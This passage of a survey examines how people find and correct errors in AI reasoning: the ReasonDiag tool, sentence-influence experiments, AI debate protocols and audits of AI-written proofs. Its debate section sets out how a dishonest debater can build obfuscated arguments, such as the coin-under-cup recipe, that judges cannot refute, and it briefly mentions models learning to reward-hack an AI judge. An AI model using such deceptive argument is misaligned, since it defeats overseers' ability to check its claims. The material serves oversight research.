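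ReasonDiag splits the trace into sentences and uses GPT-5 to label each one's role, such as planning, calculating or expressing doubt. It filters out sentences that make no checkable claim, then identifies the premises of the rest. Each remaining sentence can be factually wrong or fail to follow from its premises. Suppose the question is how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025, and the model writes that the launch was in 1992. This is a factual error, because the launch was in 1990. The model's next sentence says it will subtract 1992 from 2025, which follows logically from the wrong date.

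To check a factual claim, the tool searches the web for evidence for and against it. If the sources conflict or it finds none, it flags the sentence and leaves the decision to the user.

To check the logic, a language model translates the sentence and its premises into formulas, then turns those into a short program for Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together. Chen and colleagues intend the check to flag even a small leap or an unstated assumption, so it might well flag the concert's ticket revenue.

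Translating a step into Lean can also introduce errors. *LeanPRM* gives an example of a written step that correctly uses the fact that *x* − *y* divides *xᵐ* − *yᵐ*. The Lean version refers to this fact in a form that the installed library doesn't accept, so the system labels the step a misapplied theorem. A user who saw only the label would look for a mathematical mistake that wasn't there.

The main display is a horizontal line with one small circle per step. Red arcs run forward from a faulty step to the later steps it affects, and grey arcs run back from expressions of doubt to whatever they concern. A second view groups the steps into sections and distinguishes root errors from inherited ones. A step that seems correct in itself but depends on a faulty premise has a green centre and a red outline. The user can click on a faulty step to see the evidence against it, or follow lines back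 to its premises and forward to its consequences.

The graph that helped students check school arithmetic showed a short solution with an injected error. ReasonDiag has to infer both the graph and the errors from a much longer text.

### False alarms that spread

To measure how well the tool does this, Chen and colleagues had a pool of ten annotators label the sentences in 13 traces, and one of the authors settled disagreements. They compared the tool with two simpler methods that ask GPT-5 directly for errors. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong sentences that the method flags. The figures are averages over the traces.

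| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonDiag | 30.6% | 80.1% |
| Direct yes-or-no question for each sentence | 43.2% | 65.8% |
| Prompt adapted from a test of whole sections | 5.1% | 4.1% |

These averages would mean, very roughly, that on a trace with ten wrong sentences, ReasonDiag finds eight and also flags 18 sound ones. Asking about each sentence directly, without the pipeline's extra steps, would find between six and seven and flag about nine sound ones. ReasonDiag's recall was higher than the direct question's on seven of the 13 traces, equal on three and lower on three.

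When the tool wrongly flags an early step, it follows the dependency graph and also flags the steps that rely on it, which accounts for 44.48% of all its false alarms. In one trace, the model stated that any sum of consecutive integers is a difference of two triangular numbers. This is a standard fact for positive integers, but the web search returned a related claim that wasn't equivalent, and the tool treated it as a refutation. The tool then flagged a run of 18 steps because of this statement. Another flagged run in the same trace was 98 steps long.

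Chen and colleagues argue that such errors are easier to handle than scattered ones. A user can trace a long red stretch back to one or two statements, check those and dismiss the rest. They also prefer false alarms to missed errors, because a missed error leaves the user to search the full trace with no idea where to look.

The argument is fair if the user can tell that the flagged statement is true. Someone who knows about triangular numbers can dismiss 18 warnings in a minute. An overseer who couldn't have written the reasoning may instead trust the warning, "correct" a true statement and revise everything that depends on it, doing more damage the better they are at carrying corrections through.

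### Two diagnoses and sixteen interviews

Sixteen people at a university then tried the tool on two faulty traces, in sessions of about 50 minutes. One of them, a mathematics undergraduate who knew little about AI, examined a 97-step trace of a calculation that required borrowing between digits. She first looked at how the errors were distributed and noticed that the calculation steps were wrong unusually often. After several exploratory checks, she turned to the final answer, saw the red outline that marked it as depending on an error, and followed the red path back to its source. The model had written that it must borrow one from the thousands digit but had not reduced that digit.

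She also noticed errors with no long arcs leading away from them. The model expressed doubt after these steps. It had reached an impossible value, such as a digit equal to 10, and immediately tried to repair the mistake by adjusting earlier digits, sometimes successfully. The display let her distinguish these errors from the one that reached the answer, which a list of wrong sentences would not have done.

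The other case came from a PhD student in machine learning, who examined a question about a baseball player's 1977 season. The model first recalled some statistics with phrases such as "but I'm not sure". Later steps repeated the same numbers as established facts, although the model had found no new evidence. The graph also helped the student notice an unfinished line of reasoning about another player, Roy White. It gathered relevant facts and then stopped, with no arrow connecting it to the answer.

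On average, participants rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps, but 5.44 for how clearly the overview showed errors spreading. When one step affects many others, the lines pile up, and one participant said that "it becomes impossible to tell which node connects to which". Another found that working out why a step was wrong still took a fair amount of reasoning after the tool had pointed to it.

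These ratings record what people thought of the tool. Chen and colleagues don't report how many participants named the right step, and nobody did the same tasks with plain text for comparison. Their conclusion that ReasonDiag works better than reading the text alone is plausible, but the interviews can't establish it. Zhou and colleagues' experiment with students had its problems, but it did measure localisation.

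ReasonDiag also marks errors without resolving them. Several participants complained about this, and some wanted to edit the faulty steps directly. After a correction, the red arcs show a user which places to revisit, though some links may be missing. But the user has to work out the new values elsewhere, and the study did not test whether anyone could use the arcs to update everything that needed to change.

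## Can readers tell which steps influenced which?

ReasonDiag's arcs show what each step logically depends on. Without such a display, readers have to guess which later steps a correction affects and, if they hand the corrected text back to the model, what the model will change. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which earlier sentence led a model to write a later one. People picked the right sentence 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

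### Deleting a sentence to see what changes

To test whether one sentence in a reasoning trace influenced a later one, the experimenters deleted the earlier sentence, kept everything else the same and had the model write the later sentence again. If the new version meant something different, they concluded that the deleted sentence had influenced the later one.

Suppose a model working on the concert budget writes the four sentences in the table and then the target sentence, "So hiring the chairs costs $360." The last column shows what it might write instead of the target after each deletion.

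| Deleted sentence | Does the target logically rely on it? | What the model then writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. There are 12 rows of 15 chairs. | Yes, through sentence 2 | So hiring the chairs costs $360. |
| 2. That makes 180 chairs. | Yes | So hiring them costs 12 × 15 × $2, or $360. |
| 3. Let me do the costs first. | No | Staff take 30 chairs, which leaves 150 to sell. |
| 4. Each chair costs $2 to hire. | Yes | Each chair costs $2 to hire. |

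Only sentence 3 counts as an influence, although it contains no numbers. Sentence 2 doesn't count because the model redoes the multiplication when that sentence is removed. The test has to exclude sentence 4, because removing it leaves the text ending exactly where the model first wrote that sentence, and the model writes it again.

Levy and colleagues had the models always choose the most probable next word, so that chance could not produce a difference. Another language model then rated out of ten how similar the old and new sentences were. The researchers counted a rating of 2 or below as a change and 8 or above as no change, and ignored anything in between. They checked 200 of these judgements by hand and agreed with all of them.

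### Fifty questions for eighty graduates

The traces came from two openly available models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, working on 15 school word problems from GSM8K. Each question showed the problem and the trace up to a target sentence, with four earlier sentences marked. Only one of the four would change the target if deleted, and participants had to pick it. As a hint, they saw the start of the sentence the model would have written instead of the target.

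Levy and colleagues recruited 80 people through Prolific, an online service for finding research participants. All were native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree. They all answered the same 50 questions, with a bonus for high scores. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%.

Pooling people's answers helped a little. On 25 of the questions, at least half the participants chose the same sentence, and that choice was right on ten of them (40%). (The abstract gives 42%, which is impossible with 25 questions because eleven right answers would make 44%.)

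### Why a good premise can be a wrong answer

In one problem, Toulouse has twice as many sheep as Charleston, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Seattle has 20. The target sentence calculates Charleston's flock as 4 times 20. The right answer was the sentence saying that Seattle has 20 sheep, but readers most often chose the one saying that Charleston has four times as many as Seattle. The calculation relies on that fact too, but the model had repeated it just before the target sentence, so deleting its first mention changed nothing.

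Another problem asks for the price of 16 glasses when every second glass is discounted. The model calculates a total of $64 and then writes the target sentence, "Wait, is that right?" Readers most often chose the sentence that calculates the discounted price, but the right answer was the first sentence of the trace, "Okay, let's see." Without it, the model would have gone on to state the total instead of writing the target sentence. It is hard to see how anyone could have worked this out by reading the trace.

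These examples involve both the dependency graph and an influence graph, which has an arrow from each sentence to the later sentences that the model would have written differently without it. Someone who understands the sheep problem perfectly can draw the dependency graph and still fail the test, because Levy and colleagues marked answers against the influence graph. Their 29% result is therefore poor evidence about whether people can see which steps follow from which.

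The same three researchers and a colleague later offered an analogy for how the graphs can differ. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) describes a person solving a problem on a whiteboard. The person's memory is wiped every ten seconds, and they can add only one word each time. The notes have to help that person continue. They may well read like a sensible derivation, but they need not record every calculation or mean the same thing to the writer as to a visitor.

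### Restarting the model from different points

Researchers can also measure a sentence's influence without deleting it. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) had a model restart its reasoning 100 times from just before a sentence and 100 times from just after it, then compared the final answers. To isolate the sentence's contribution, they counted restarts from the first set only if the model replaced the sentence with one that had a different meaning.

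One problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, making 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and takes only three. In its thirteenth sentence, the model set out to convert the number to decimal first. Restarts from successive points before that sentence were steadily less accurate, but restarts from just after it were much more accurate.

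Across 20 traces on ten hard maths problems, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt typically changed the final answer more than sentences that calculated something. This may be because a plan largely determines which calculations follow, so once the plan is set, the model would write them anyway. The answer still depends logically on those calculations, and a mistake in one could make it wrong.

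Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, used similar restarts and found two sentences in one trace that look almost interchangeable, both raising the possibility that the model has made a mistake. The earlier one had no effect on the chance of reaching the model's eventual answer, while the later one, which questions the position of a particular point, increased it from about 52% to 94%.

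They also had language models read traces and pick out the sentences that mattered. The best of these judges scored about a ninth of the highest score possible given the noise in the measurements. Judges trained on measured examples did much better, mainly on traces that ended in a wrong answer. All the judges were fairly small open models, and stronger ones may do better, but the difficulty is evidently not limited to human readers.

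People can agree closely on a graph of the text itself. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) had two people separately draw arrows for inferences, plans, doubts and corrections in each of 31 traces. Their agreement was 0.92 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators were four of the paper's authors, so ordinary readers would probably agree less.

Lee and colleagues then used one of the influence measures in *Thought Anchors* to try to predict such arrows in a larger set annotated by language models. That measure hides a sentence from the model's later processing and records how the probabilities of the following words change. It predicted the arrows little better than choosing the nearest sentences did.

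The influence measures don't agree well with one another either. Bogdan and colleagues compared hiding sentences with restarting the model and found an average correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. They consider this substantial, given that the methods capture partly different effects and the restarts are noisy. But the disagreement also means that Levy and colleagues' answer key depends on their choice to measure influence by deletion, and participants might have scored differently against a key based on another method.

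### How far the 29% generalises

Participants scored 37.8% on traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% on traces from Qwen3-32B, and the Qwen score is worse than random guessing. The gap between the two models is about four times the overall advantage over guessing, so the 29% average is little help in predicting how people would score on a third model's traces.

The kind of text also matters. The targets came from the first 20 sentences of each trace, where much of the text restates a school problem and announces what the model will do. Facts that the experimenters deleted were usually still in the question. In a long proof, a result may appear only once, and deleting it could do far more damage. The dependency and influence graphs might then be more alike, but neither experiment tested this.

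Levy and colleagues say they avoided misleading options because the three wrong choices were random sentences with no measured influence. But a sentence without influence can still be an excellent premise, as the sheep problem shows, so it can mislead a careful reader. The test also excluded the sentence immediately before each target, which is often the most obvious thing the target relies on.

Removing an influential sentence can change a later sentence without changing the result. In a question about a dance class, the model finds a quarter of 16 by dividing by 4. Without the influential sentence, it would have started multiplying 16 by 0.25, which gives the same number. Someone correcting an argument could ignore this change of method because they would care about the number.

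Participants' backgrounds made no detectable difference. Those with a science or technical degree scored 28% and the others 30%, and people who already knew about reasoning traces did no better than those who didn't. Spending longer on a question didn't help. However, everyone was a graduate, and only 12 people were new to reasoning traces. No one was trained on the task, so practice with a particular model might still help.

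*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) reports a more reassuring result. It measures how much easier each step of a model's solution is to predict when the earlier steps are available, then divides that gain between the step's logical premises and the other earlier steps. For one Qwen model, most of the gain came from the premises and 18–26% came from other steps. For the final answer, other steps contributed only 3–5%.

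The calculation tends to overstate how much the premises contribute, because it counts information that other steps also contain. It also relies on a language model to identify the premises. Even so, the result suggests that models mostly draw on what their steps logically depend on. This is compatible with the sheep problem, because a premise can supply the information for a step even if deleting one copy of it makes no difference.

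A tool with access to a model's internal activity may be able to recover more than a reader who has only the text. *LLMs Think with DAGs* (2026) reports that properties of a dependency graph can be recovered from this activity as the model reasons. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* reports that simple classifiers can predict which sentences are influential from the same kind of data.

### What a dependency display can predict

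The premise links from Mukherjee and colleagues' method form a dependency graph, as do ReasonDiag's arcs. Chen and colleagues took their sentence-role labels from *Thought Anchors* but did not use its influence measurements to draw the arcs. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) explicitly treats a reasoning graph as something the model produces and does not claim that it depicts the hidden process.

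The dependency graph is the right one for a person who corrects an argument by hand. When the chair count changes from 170 to 180, the arrow from it to the hire cost shows that the $340 is out of date. An influence graph based on deletion could be harmful here. In the five-sentence example, it would have no arrow to the hire cost from the chair count, but it would have one from "Let me do the costs first."

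The dependency graph is less useful for predicting how the model will revise its work. It correctly shows that the hire cost should change, but the model may copy the old $340 from a summary further down, or change the parking estimate because the hall will be fuller. An early correction may also fail to carry through to the end of the solution. *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traced how strongly each part of a solution draws on earlier parts. In wrong solutions, the closing summary drew mostly on itself and the last few steps.

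An answer can be right even when a complete path connects a mistake to it. In the reasoning models that Lee and colleagues studied, 79.6% of faulty steps had no path to a final answer, 14.4% had a path to a wrong answer and 6.0% had a path to a right one. In that last group, a display would draw a red line from the mistake to an answer that needs no correction.

The influence measurements can't be used to predict whether a model will use a corrected step, because they come from deleting sentences rather than correcting them. If the chair count is deleted, the model can work it out again from the rows, but if the count is changed from 170 to 180, the model may or may not use the new number. Predicting that requires experiments that change the content of a step and let the model continue. Without them, an overseer can still use the dependency graph as a checklist of which steps should change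 and which should stay the same, and compare the model's revised text with it.

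## Debate experiments in which nobody could find the false step

A dependency graph is a good checklist once someone has found the faulty step, but finding that step may be harder. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes arguments for false conclusions in which neither the judge nor a knowledgeable opponent could find the flaw, even though the opponent knew there was one.

The experiments tested debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 for overseeing AI systems that know more than their overseers. Two AI systems defend opposing answers to a question, and a person who couldn't answer it alone decides between them. The debaters split a disputed claim into smaller ones, choose one of those to dispute, and repeat this until they reach a claim simple enough for the person to judge. The method was meant to work without anyone having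 to read the whole argument.

People played every role in these experiments. They debated physics problems, including ones about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. To qualify as a judge, a recruit had to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debated problems would be too hard for them.

### An argument with a flaw that neither side can place

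Barnes and Christiano call a dishonest argument obfuscated if a few false steps are enough to invalidate it, it is too long for anyone to find one of those steps by spot checks, and neither debater knows where they are. The honest debater can therefore only reply that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

Honest arguments can look the same. They too may be long and depend on every step, and a dishonest opponent can insist that there is a flaw without being able to say where. The judge then sees a complicated argument that one debater trusts and the other doesn't, and whichever step the judge checks will almost certainly be correct.

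Barnes and Christiano's simplest example is RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Computers can quickly show that such a number has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits this into two claims, that there is no factor below some number X and that there is none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these is false, but can't say which without making progress on a factoring problem that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. Barnes and Christiano consider the example simplistic because a judge could learn to distrust arguments that depend on factoring.

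They also give a recipe that works in formal logic. Suppose a debater has to defend the false claim that the concert lost money, and there is a coin under a cup. The debater states that the coin shows heads, and that if it shows heads, the concert lost money. Together, these statements imply that the concert lost money. Logicians count an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false, so exactly one of the two statements is false, whichever way the coin landed. An opponent who knows the concert made an $840 profit can tell that one is false, but can't tell which without lifting the cup. With more coins, the debater can split each statement again in a similar way. After seven rounds there are 128 statements, and still only one is false.

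Nobody would be fooled by the coin, because it has nothing to do with the concert. To use the recipe in a real debate, a dishonest debater needs sub-claims that sound like an honest debater's and have about a 50% chance of being true even if the conclusion is false. Barnes and Christiano believed they could build such arguments for every physics question they had been studying. But they don't report how often these arguments won, and they hadn't systematically shown them to other experts, who might have found the flaws.

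### What spot checks and high confidence are worth

The students who checked short arithmetic solutions usually found the faulty step, but they could read every step. Suppose instead that an argument has 100 steps, one of which is false, and the judge has time to check five at random. The judge has a 5% chance of finding the false step, and would have to check 50 steps to have an even chance.

Five successful checks also provide little reassurance. If the judge initially thinks the argument is equally likely to be sound or to have one false step, the checks lower the probability of a flaw only from 50% to about 49%.

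A long argument can be likely to contain an error even when each step looks almost certain. If each of 100 steps looks 99% likely to be true and the risks are independent, the probability that all of them hold is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To reach 90%, each step would have to be about 99.9% likely. Barnes and Christiano had this problem with honest arguments. Two of their honest argument trees had around 30 claims each with less than half of the argument filled in, and judges often needed to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater.

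But the risks may not be independent. In the coin argument, each of the 128 statements is more than 99% likely to be true, but the probability that they are all true is zero. At the other extreme, 100 steps that depend on the same measurement might be either all true or all false, and then the whole argument could be 99% likely to hold. Ratings of the individual steps can't distinguish these cases.

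### Judges who saw one step each

Even a judge who reaches the false step may not recognise that it is false. The research nonprofit Ought tested this in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), using claims about Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then supported the claim with sub-claims, and each sub-claim with short quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument.

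Each judge saw one step. Some saw the main claim with its sub-claims and estimated how likely the claim was if all the sub-claims were true. Others saw one sub-claim with its quotations. At least four judges rated each step, and Ought accepted a claim only if every step in its argument passed. For comparison, other judges rated the claims with no evidence, or with quotations but no sub-claims.

| Form of the argument | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
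|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| Claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 |
| Claim, sub-claims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 |

Evidence clearly helped, but splitting the argument into sub-claims made almost no difference. These figures also overstate performance, because Ought chose the acceptance thresholds after seeing the data, to accept few false claims. For the arguments with sub-claims, the best rule rejected a claim if roughly the lowest rating any judge gave any step was below 23%. A more ordinary rule, applied to the same judgements, accepted nine of the 25 false claims and rejected 12 of the 24 true ones.

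In eight of those nine mistakes, the judges overlooked missing evidence. One false claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The sub-claims mentioned the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading, but none showed that the reviewer was glad about the political statement. The excitement was about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point out the gap because rebuttals had to be quotations, and a quotation can't show that evidence is missing.

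Ought's rule that every step must pass also makes judges more likely to reject sound arguments as the arguments get longer. These arguments averaged about four steps. If judges had an independent 10% chance of wrongly failing each sound step, they would reject about a third of sound four-step arguments and nearly all sound 100-step ones.

The experiment shows that people who see only the faulty step often miss the fault. It didn't test obfuscation, since anyone who read the whole review could see that a false claim was false.

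### Cross-examination

Barnes and Christiano had already added cross-examination to their rules to stop debaters from exploiting vague wording. A debater could say something ambiguous early on and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. Cross-examining an AI debater involves saving a copy of it whenever it makes a statement and letting the opponent question that copy, which doesn't know which part of the argument was later disputed. If the copy's answers conflict with the debater's later ones, the judge can see the inconsistency.

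This works against a debater that changes its story, but a debater with an obfuscated argument doesn't need to, because it doesn't know where the flaw is either.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a stricter version. One debater works through a computation in order, stating a probability for each next result, and the cross-examiner either accepts the probability or stops and disputes it. The judge then has to settle only the disputed probability. But the debater has to produce every step, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that an argument in steps a person can check may be far too long for an AI system to write out, even if the system's own computation is short.

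### Winning without finding the flaw

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) no longer required the opponent to find the false step. One AI system, the prover, answers a question and defends its answer. The other, the estimator, only has to give probabilities.

The estimator first gives a probability that the main claim is true. The prover labels this figure too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims. The estimator gives probabilities for those, including how they depend on one another. If the new figures conflict with the old one in the direction the prover named, the prover gains points and the estimator loses them. The prover then picks a sub-claim for the next round. At the end, a person judges the last remaining claim, and the prover scores if the estimator's figure was wrong in the direction the prover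 named. Later rounds carry more points, so an estimator can't gain by lying early and becoming honest later.

The prover could present the argument with one false step in 100 as ten blocks of ten steps. The estimator can tell that the conclusion is wrong but not why. It reports that exactly one block contains an error and gives each block a 10% chance of being that block. The prover picks a block, and the estimator gives each of its steps a 1% chance of being false. These probabilities are consistent, since ten times 1% is 10%. Unless the prover has better information about where the error is, it can't expect to gain by disputing them.

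With the estimator, the overseer therefore learns not to trust the false argument's conclusion. But nobody learns which step to fix, so there is no correction to carry through.

The main theorem gives two bounds on the prover's expected score, where *d* is the number of rounds and ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors in its sub-claims. A prover that answers honestly and has a sufficiently stable argument can expect to score at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever the estimator does. For any prover, there is an estimator that needs only moderately more computing power and limits the prover's expected score to 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times its share of correct answers, plus a small margin. Against that estimator, a prover that is right 60% of the time can expect at most about 60% of the score an honest one can guarantee.

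The second part holds on average over many questions, so it guarantees nothing about any particular answer. It also proves only that a good estimator exists. The proof constructs one using the true answers, which nobody has, so in practice training would have to find the estimator some other way. The limit on how much computation the estimator needs also grows very quickly with the number of sub-claims per round. Ten sub-claims per round, as in the example, would multiply that limit by about a billion, so real splits would have to be smaller.

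### Arguments that can survive a few errors

The theorem's main restriction is stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has at most a small probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of published studies found effective. To overturn that majority, a quarter of the favourable studies, or a sixth of all the studies, would have to be wrong. An error that always overturned the conclusion would therefore have to affect the favourable studies with an average probability of at least 25%, so ρ = 4. In a 100-step argument that needs every step, making one random step false always breaks the argument, but each step has only a 1% chance of being the false one, so ρ = 100.

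(The paper had its own faulty step. An earlier version defined stability using conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem, and three of the authors later found and fixed it.)

If an honest prover can find only an unstable argument, it will lose on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their rules can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones, and rejecting both is safer. But Barnes wrote, in a comment on a shorter account of the method, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), that the method excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, including proofs that need every step. Barnes also thought the method didn't solve the original physics examples, although the honest debaters in those tests might have done better with several independent lines of evidence.

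*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) makes the restriction an explicit rule. Suppose a debater claims that a majority of 99 papers support a conclusion. If the debater says two-thirds of them do, when in fact most do not, an opponent who checks one of that two-thirds at random has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a false claim. If the debater says exactly 50 do, a single false claim would be enough to overturn the majority, and the opponent might have to check all 50 papers to find it. Under the new rules, the opponent can win by showing that the argument is too sensitive, and otherwise picks a sub-claim to dispute.

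The chance of picking a false claim is at least 1/ρ in each round. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, on average at least one debate in 64 would reach a false claim at the bottom, where there could be 99³ claims (nearly a million) to search. These guarantees apply to each question separately. When the opponent wins by reaching a false claim, the judge has a specific error to correct, which the prover–estimator method may not provide.

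Li and colleagues also prove that no debate rules can do much better if they treat human judgement as a black box that answers questions, because the number of questions needed must grow in proportion to ρᵈ. For the 100-step argument, this means a search takes at least as many questions as checking everything.

### Experiments in 2025 and 2026

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small Llama models to play the prover and the estimator, using questions about long passages of text. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, the prover's behaviour barely changed, and its sub-claims often had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and how models learn. They say that scale wasn't the cause, which is hard to accept when the largest model had only 8 billion parameters. The debates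 were also shallow, and they didn't measure obfuscation. They rightly say that the results don't refute the method, since the models never learned to use it.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people judged debates in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of claims about unfamiliar science and technology. The experiments involved 507 people across five set-ups. Among those who judged a debate alone and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among those who questioned a single AI adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement from debate is encouraging, but the final accuracy was only 7.6 percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing.

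Carro and colleagues also tested whether a correction carried over to a related question. After a debate about US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, for example, a participant might be asked whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. People got 58.4% of such questions right, which was not significantly above chance. Carro and colleagues say this suggests the benefit transfers, because the score is so close to 57.6%. But the uncertainty is large enough that people's performance on related questions could have been anywhere from 13 points worse to 15 points better.

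Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, so the judges could read everything, which limits the experiment as a test of obfuscation. Other recent work has similar limits. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge*, found that debate improved on a single adviser only when the AI judge was capable enough. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), debate made models less likely to learn to please an AI judge with wrong answers to maths problems. Neither result shows what happens when both debaters know that an argument is false but can't find the error.

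In a 2025 reply to Barnes, Irving said that experiments since the original paper had been too underpowered to detect the problem. The theory is also incomplete. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists as an open question whether counterarguments and cross-examination could be restored to the prover–estimator method without making obfuscation possible again.

### What a dependency graph can add

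Barnes and Christiano's argument trees are dependency graphs, but drawing them didn't reveal the errors. At the early branches it was unclear which half of the tree contained the mistake, and the researchers saw no way to find it except by looking at every claim.

A graph helps much more when someone can recognise a wrong result partway through. Suppose a chain has 100 steps and the first error spoils every later result. A person who can tell whether the result of step 50 is right knows which half to search, and can find the error with seven such tests. A treasurer who remembers last year's ticket revenue could narrow down a mistake in the concert budget this way. With RSA-2048, the tests are the hard part. Anyone who could tell whether it had a factor below any given number could find one in about a thousand tests by repeatedly halving the range.

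Removing irrelevant steps helps too. If the graph shows that only 20 of the 100 steps lead to the conclusion, five random checks among those will find a single false step 25% of the time instead of 5%.

A graph can also show that a conclusion rests on several independent lines of evidence, so that one error won't overturn it. To show this, the graph has to record how the premises combine, because arrows from 99 papers to a conclusion look the same whether the conclusion needs a majority of them or all 99.

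If the conclusion needs every step and nobody can test the intermediate results, the graph gives no reason to check one step before another. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could be required to prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean and use debate only for claims that rest on uncertain evidence. Lean avoids the sampling problem because it checks every step. Without a formal proof, a person has to read every step, as experts have done with some of the long proofs that AI systems wrote in 2026.

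## Experts auditing AI-written proofs in 2026

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI released proofs of ten results on long-standing open problems, from sphere packing to quantum games. According to *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal OpenAI model found the arguments, people wrote them up with the model's help, and the model then formalised each one in Lean. Each proof therefore exists in both prose and Lean code, but Lean has checked only the code.

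*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) combines 18 reports by reviewers who read the prose of the ten chapters, each covering one result. Sienicki and Sienicki found no surviving confirmed error in a principal result. An early review reported an error in Chapter 6, but a later version withdrew it.

They sort the reviewers' criticisms into four kinds, which the concert budget can illustrate.

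| Verdict | Meaning | Equivalent in the concert budget |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed error | A false statement, an invalid inference, a violated condition or a counterexample | 12 × 15 = 170 |
| Unresolved gap | A necessary step without enough justification for someone else to verify it | The revenue depends on every seat selling, and nothing supports that |
| Expository omission | A missing derivation that a reader can recover without changing the claim | The budget gives 150 seats for sale without showing 180 − 30 |
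| Verification incomplete | The checking did not go deep enough for a judgement either way | The treasurer ran out of time before reaching the hire cost |

Chapter 10 has an expository omission, for example, because the manuscript calls an optimisation "direct" and leaves out the steps.

Not all of the 18 reports are complete checks. One reviewer of Chapter 1 recalculated a central constant, about 0.6044, but did not rederive every estimate. Chapters 4, 6 and 9 had only one report each. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that they are not independent of the record they summarise, because they also organised the project and contributed to the reviews.

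Nobody had injected errors into these proofs, so the audit can't show what share of errors the reviewers would have found. A clean result could mean that the proofs are sound or that the reviewers missed something. The Lean certificates make it more likely that the proofs of the main theorems are sound, if the formal statements match the published ones, but they are weaker evidence about the individual steps in the prose.

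Later mathematics helps in a similar way. Chapter 7 shows that a lattice problem important to cryptography is hard to approximate within a factor of *n*^(1/400). A later paper raises the exponent to almost 1/8. If that theorem is right and uses the same definitions, OpenAI's conclusion follows from it, even if some step in OpenAI's own proof is wrong.

### The missing overbar

Chapter 6 is about two players who play many rounds of a quantum game at once. An early reviewer mistakenly reported that a condition in one of its lemmas was the wrong way round. The lemma takes a set of rounds that the players have won and requires their average chance of losing one of the remaining rounds to exceed some number δ. A W with a bar over it stands for losing round *i*, and a W without the bar stands for winning it. Software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, so the reviewer saw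 a condition about winning.

The difference is serious because arguments of this type usually add rounds to D one at a time and show that the chance of winning all of them keeps falling. If δ is 10% and the players have at least that chance of losing each round as it joins the set, their chance of winning all of the first 20 rounds is at most 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Without the bar, the condition requires only that they have more than a 10% chance of winning. Players who always win meet that condition, and their chance of winning all 20 rounds is still 100%. The objection was therefore reasonable for the altered formula, and Sienicki and Sienicki note that it could even support a counterexample.

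The revised review of 25 August withdrew the objection after a check of the typeset page showed that it did not apply to OpenAI's formula. The review now records no confirmed mathematical defect in the part of the argument it examined.

This is a failure of localisation that better mathematics would not have prevented. The reviewer gave a good reason for rejecting a precise step, but that step was not in the paper. If OpenAI had accepted the objection, reversing the condition would have turned a sound step into a root error. Anyone who then carried the "correction" through the chapter would have spread the error, as could happen with ReasonDiag's false alarm about triangular numbers.

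The withdrawal was also a correction that had to reach anyone who had relied on the original report. A news summary stored in November still described the withdrawn version. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend keeping withdrawn objections on the record, with the reasons for withdrawal, so that readers who find the old claim can learn what happened to it. They also recommend checking the original source whenever an objection depends on a sign, a complement, an index or a hypothesis, which would have taken a few minutes in this case.

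### A check that nobody finished

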